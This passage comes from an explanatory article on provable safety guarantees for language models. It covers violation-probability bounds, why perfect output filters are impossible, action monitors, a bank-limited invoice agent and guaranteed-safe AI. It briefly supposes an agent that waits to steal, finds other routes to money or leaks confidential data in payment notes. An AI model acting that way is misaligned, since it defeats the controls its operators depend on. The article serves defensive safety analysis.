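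For an upper bound, the researchers used ordinary sampling and a standard 95% confidence interval. Since 1,000 tokens are enough for only about 11 to 95 answers, the upper bounds ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%. For one prompt, the probability was at least 0.00006% with certainty and at most 4.9% with 95% confidence, so the upper bound was more than 80,000 times the lower one. The bounds also depend on the judge, which in at least three of the four experiments counted any answer that contained a word from a short list, even if the answer was useless to an attacker.

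*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves lower and upper bounds on the chance of a violation. Its program always continues the most probable unfinished answer and sorts finished answers into acceptable and violating. If the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 90%, the violating ones 2% and the unresolved ones 8%, the chance of a violation is certainly between 2% and 10%.

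Proving that a violation is very rare takes much more work. To show that its probability is below one in a million, the program must resolve all but a millionth of the total probability. If the most likely token at each step has a 90% chance, the most likely 100-token answer has a probability of only 0.003%, and the rest is spread over an enormous number of other answers. The main result is again about proving prompts risky. In tests for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic text, the program did this for up to 7.6 times as many prompts as a sampling method did.

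To cover more than one prompt, Wadhwa and colleagues draw prompts from a distribution and calculate, with 95% confidence, what share of them is risky. This share is again an average over prompts, not a worst case.

### Why a perfect filter can be impossible

A perfect filter for a rule would block every output the rule forbids and let every other output through. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) assume that the model could produce any finite text and that the rule is a fixed set of forbidden texts. They prove that a perfect filter then exists if and only if the rule is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a text breaks it. If the rule is undecidable, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, and a filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts.

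An algorithm can check any text for banned phrases, but none can tell, for every program, whether it would ever delete a file. If a program that deletes nothing is given an extra instruction to delete a file once it finishes, the new program deletes a file only if the original eventually finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

The theorem doesn't apply to a model with a maximum output length. Such a model has a finite number of possible outputs, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would be a perfect filter, although perhaps nobody knows how to compile it.

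The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error. For any distribution of outputs, some finite set of texts accounts for all but a millionth of the probability. A filter that passed only the permitted texts in that set would never let a forbidden one through and would wrongly block less than one output in a million. Mistakes can therefore be extremely rare even when perfect filtering is impossible. Amer and colleagues show only that such a filter exists, and prove that no single algorithm can construct one for every such set.

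### Limiting what the system can do

The rule about deleting files becomes easy to enforce if the software checks actions instead of text. A monitor can let any program run and stop it just before it deletes a file, without having to predict what the program will do. Amer and colleagues prove that this kind of enforcement is exact if someone has listed the forbidden actions and the monitor can see and stop every action.

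Suppose a company wants an agent to pay the 100 invoices it receives each day. Ninety are from known suppliers and average $40, six are from new suppliers, and four are for more than $500. An employee needs six minutes to handle an invoice. The company's bank can enforce limits that the agent can't change.

| What the bank allows the agent to do | Most the agent can pay out in a day | Staff time per day |
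|---|---|---|
| Make any payment | Everything in the account | None |
| Pay known suppliers up to $500 each and $5,000 a day in total | $5,000 | 1 hour |
| Make no payments | $0 | 10 hours |

The limits in the middle row require an hour of the company's work a day. With them in place, the agent can't pay out more than $5,000 a day whatever it writes, even if an attacker controls its inputs or it has been waiting for an opportunity to steal. The company doesn't need to know the agent's violation rate to rely on this limit. If it reviews payments once a week, it can lose at most $35,000 this way between reviews.

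The bound depends on the bank's software working correctly and on the agent having no other route to the money. Agents can find such routes, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The bound also covers only payments. If the agent can write a note with each payment, it could leak confidential information in the notes.

Restricting the output format works similarly. A model that can output only "approve," "reject" or "refer to a person" can't produce instructions for building a weapon, whatever the prompt. It can still approve something it should have rejected, and its output can't include the reasons for a decision.

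A chatbot has to write text to be useful, so developers can't remove that ability. If the harm is in what the text contains, the monitor has to judge the text before the user sees it, which is the filtering problem again. Restricted permissions therefore protect more against an agent that takes harmful actions than against a chatbot that reveals dangerous knowledge.

One compromise is a guarantee that covers only whether answers stay on topic. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) consider models with a narrow job, such as customer support. Their method limits the probability of off-topic answers even under attack, and they report tight limits with few additional refusals. An on-topic answer can still be harmful, though, as when a pharmacy's assistant recommends the wrong dose.

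### Guaranteed-safe AI and the problem of defining harm

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending such guarantees to powerful AI systems that act in the physical world. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification as long as the world model is accurate. The proof may instead establish an upper bound on the probability of failure.

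The proof would be attractive because it would cover untested situations without requiring anyone to know the system's goals. It would apply equally to an agent with good goals and to one that planned to misbehave in 2032. This coverage matters most for catastrophes, which developers can't safely reproduce in tests.

The undecidability theorem doesn't rule out proving that particular programs are safe. No algorithm can determine whether every possible program is safe, but a verifier can reject any program without a valid safety proof. Amer and colleagues point out that engineers have already verified an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer. However, a verifier that requires proof also rejects safe programs that nobody has managed to prove safe.

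A more serious objection is that nobody can write down a complete formal definition of harm. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge this, and their bounds are relative to whichever judge they choose. Schwinn and colleagues note that people's judgments of harm vary with culture, values and context. If a developer uses a trained classifier as the definition, a proof shows only that the classifier won't flag the model's answers, so the model could still give harmful answers that the classifier misses.

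Broadening the definition doesn't necessarily make people safer. Amer and colleagues warn that blocking permitted information can withhold a warning or a remedy. For instance, a rule against any discussion of a poison would also block advice on treating someone who had swallowed it.

Supporters of guaranteed safety can reply that a specification doesn't have to define all harm. The bank's $5,000 limit is useful without a theory of what makes a payment wrong. This reply works when a few measurable effects account for most of the danger, but even then the specification can leave out something important. Suppose engineers prove that an insulin pump never exceeds a certain dose. The patient can't die of an overdose from the pump but could still die from too little insulin. The engineers could add a minimum dose, but the right minimum depends on the patient's meals, exercise and blood sugar, so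 the proof would be only as good as their model of the patient. Proving that a chatbot's answers are harmless would require a model of what each reader will do with them.
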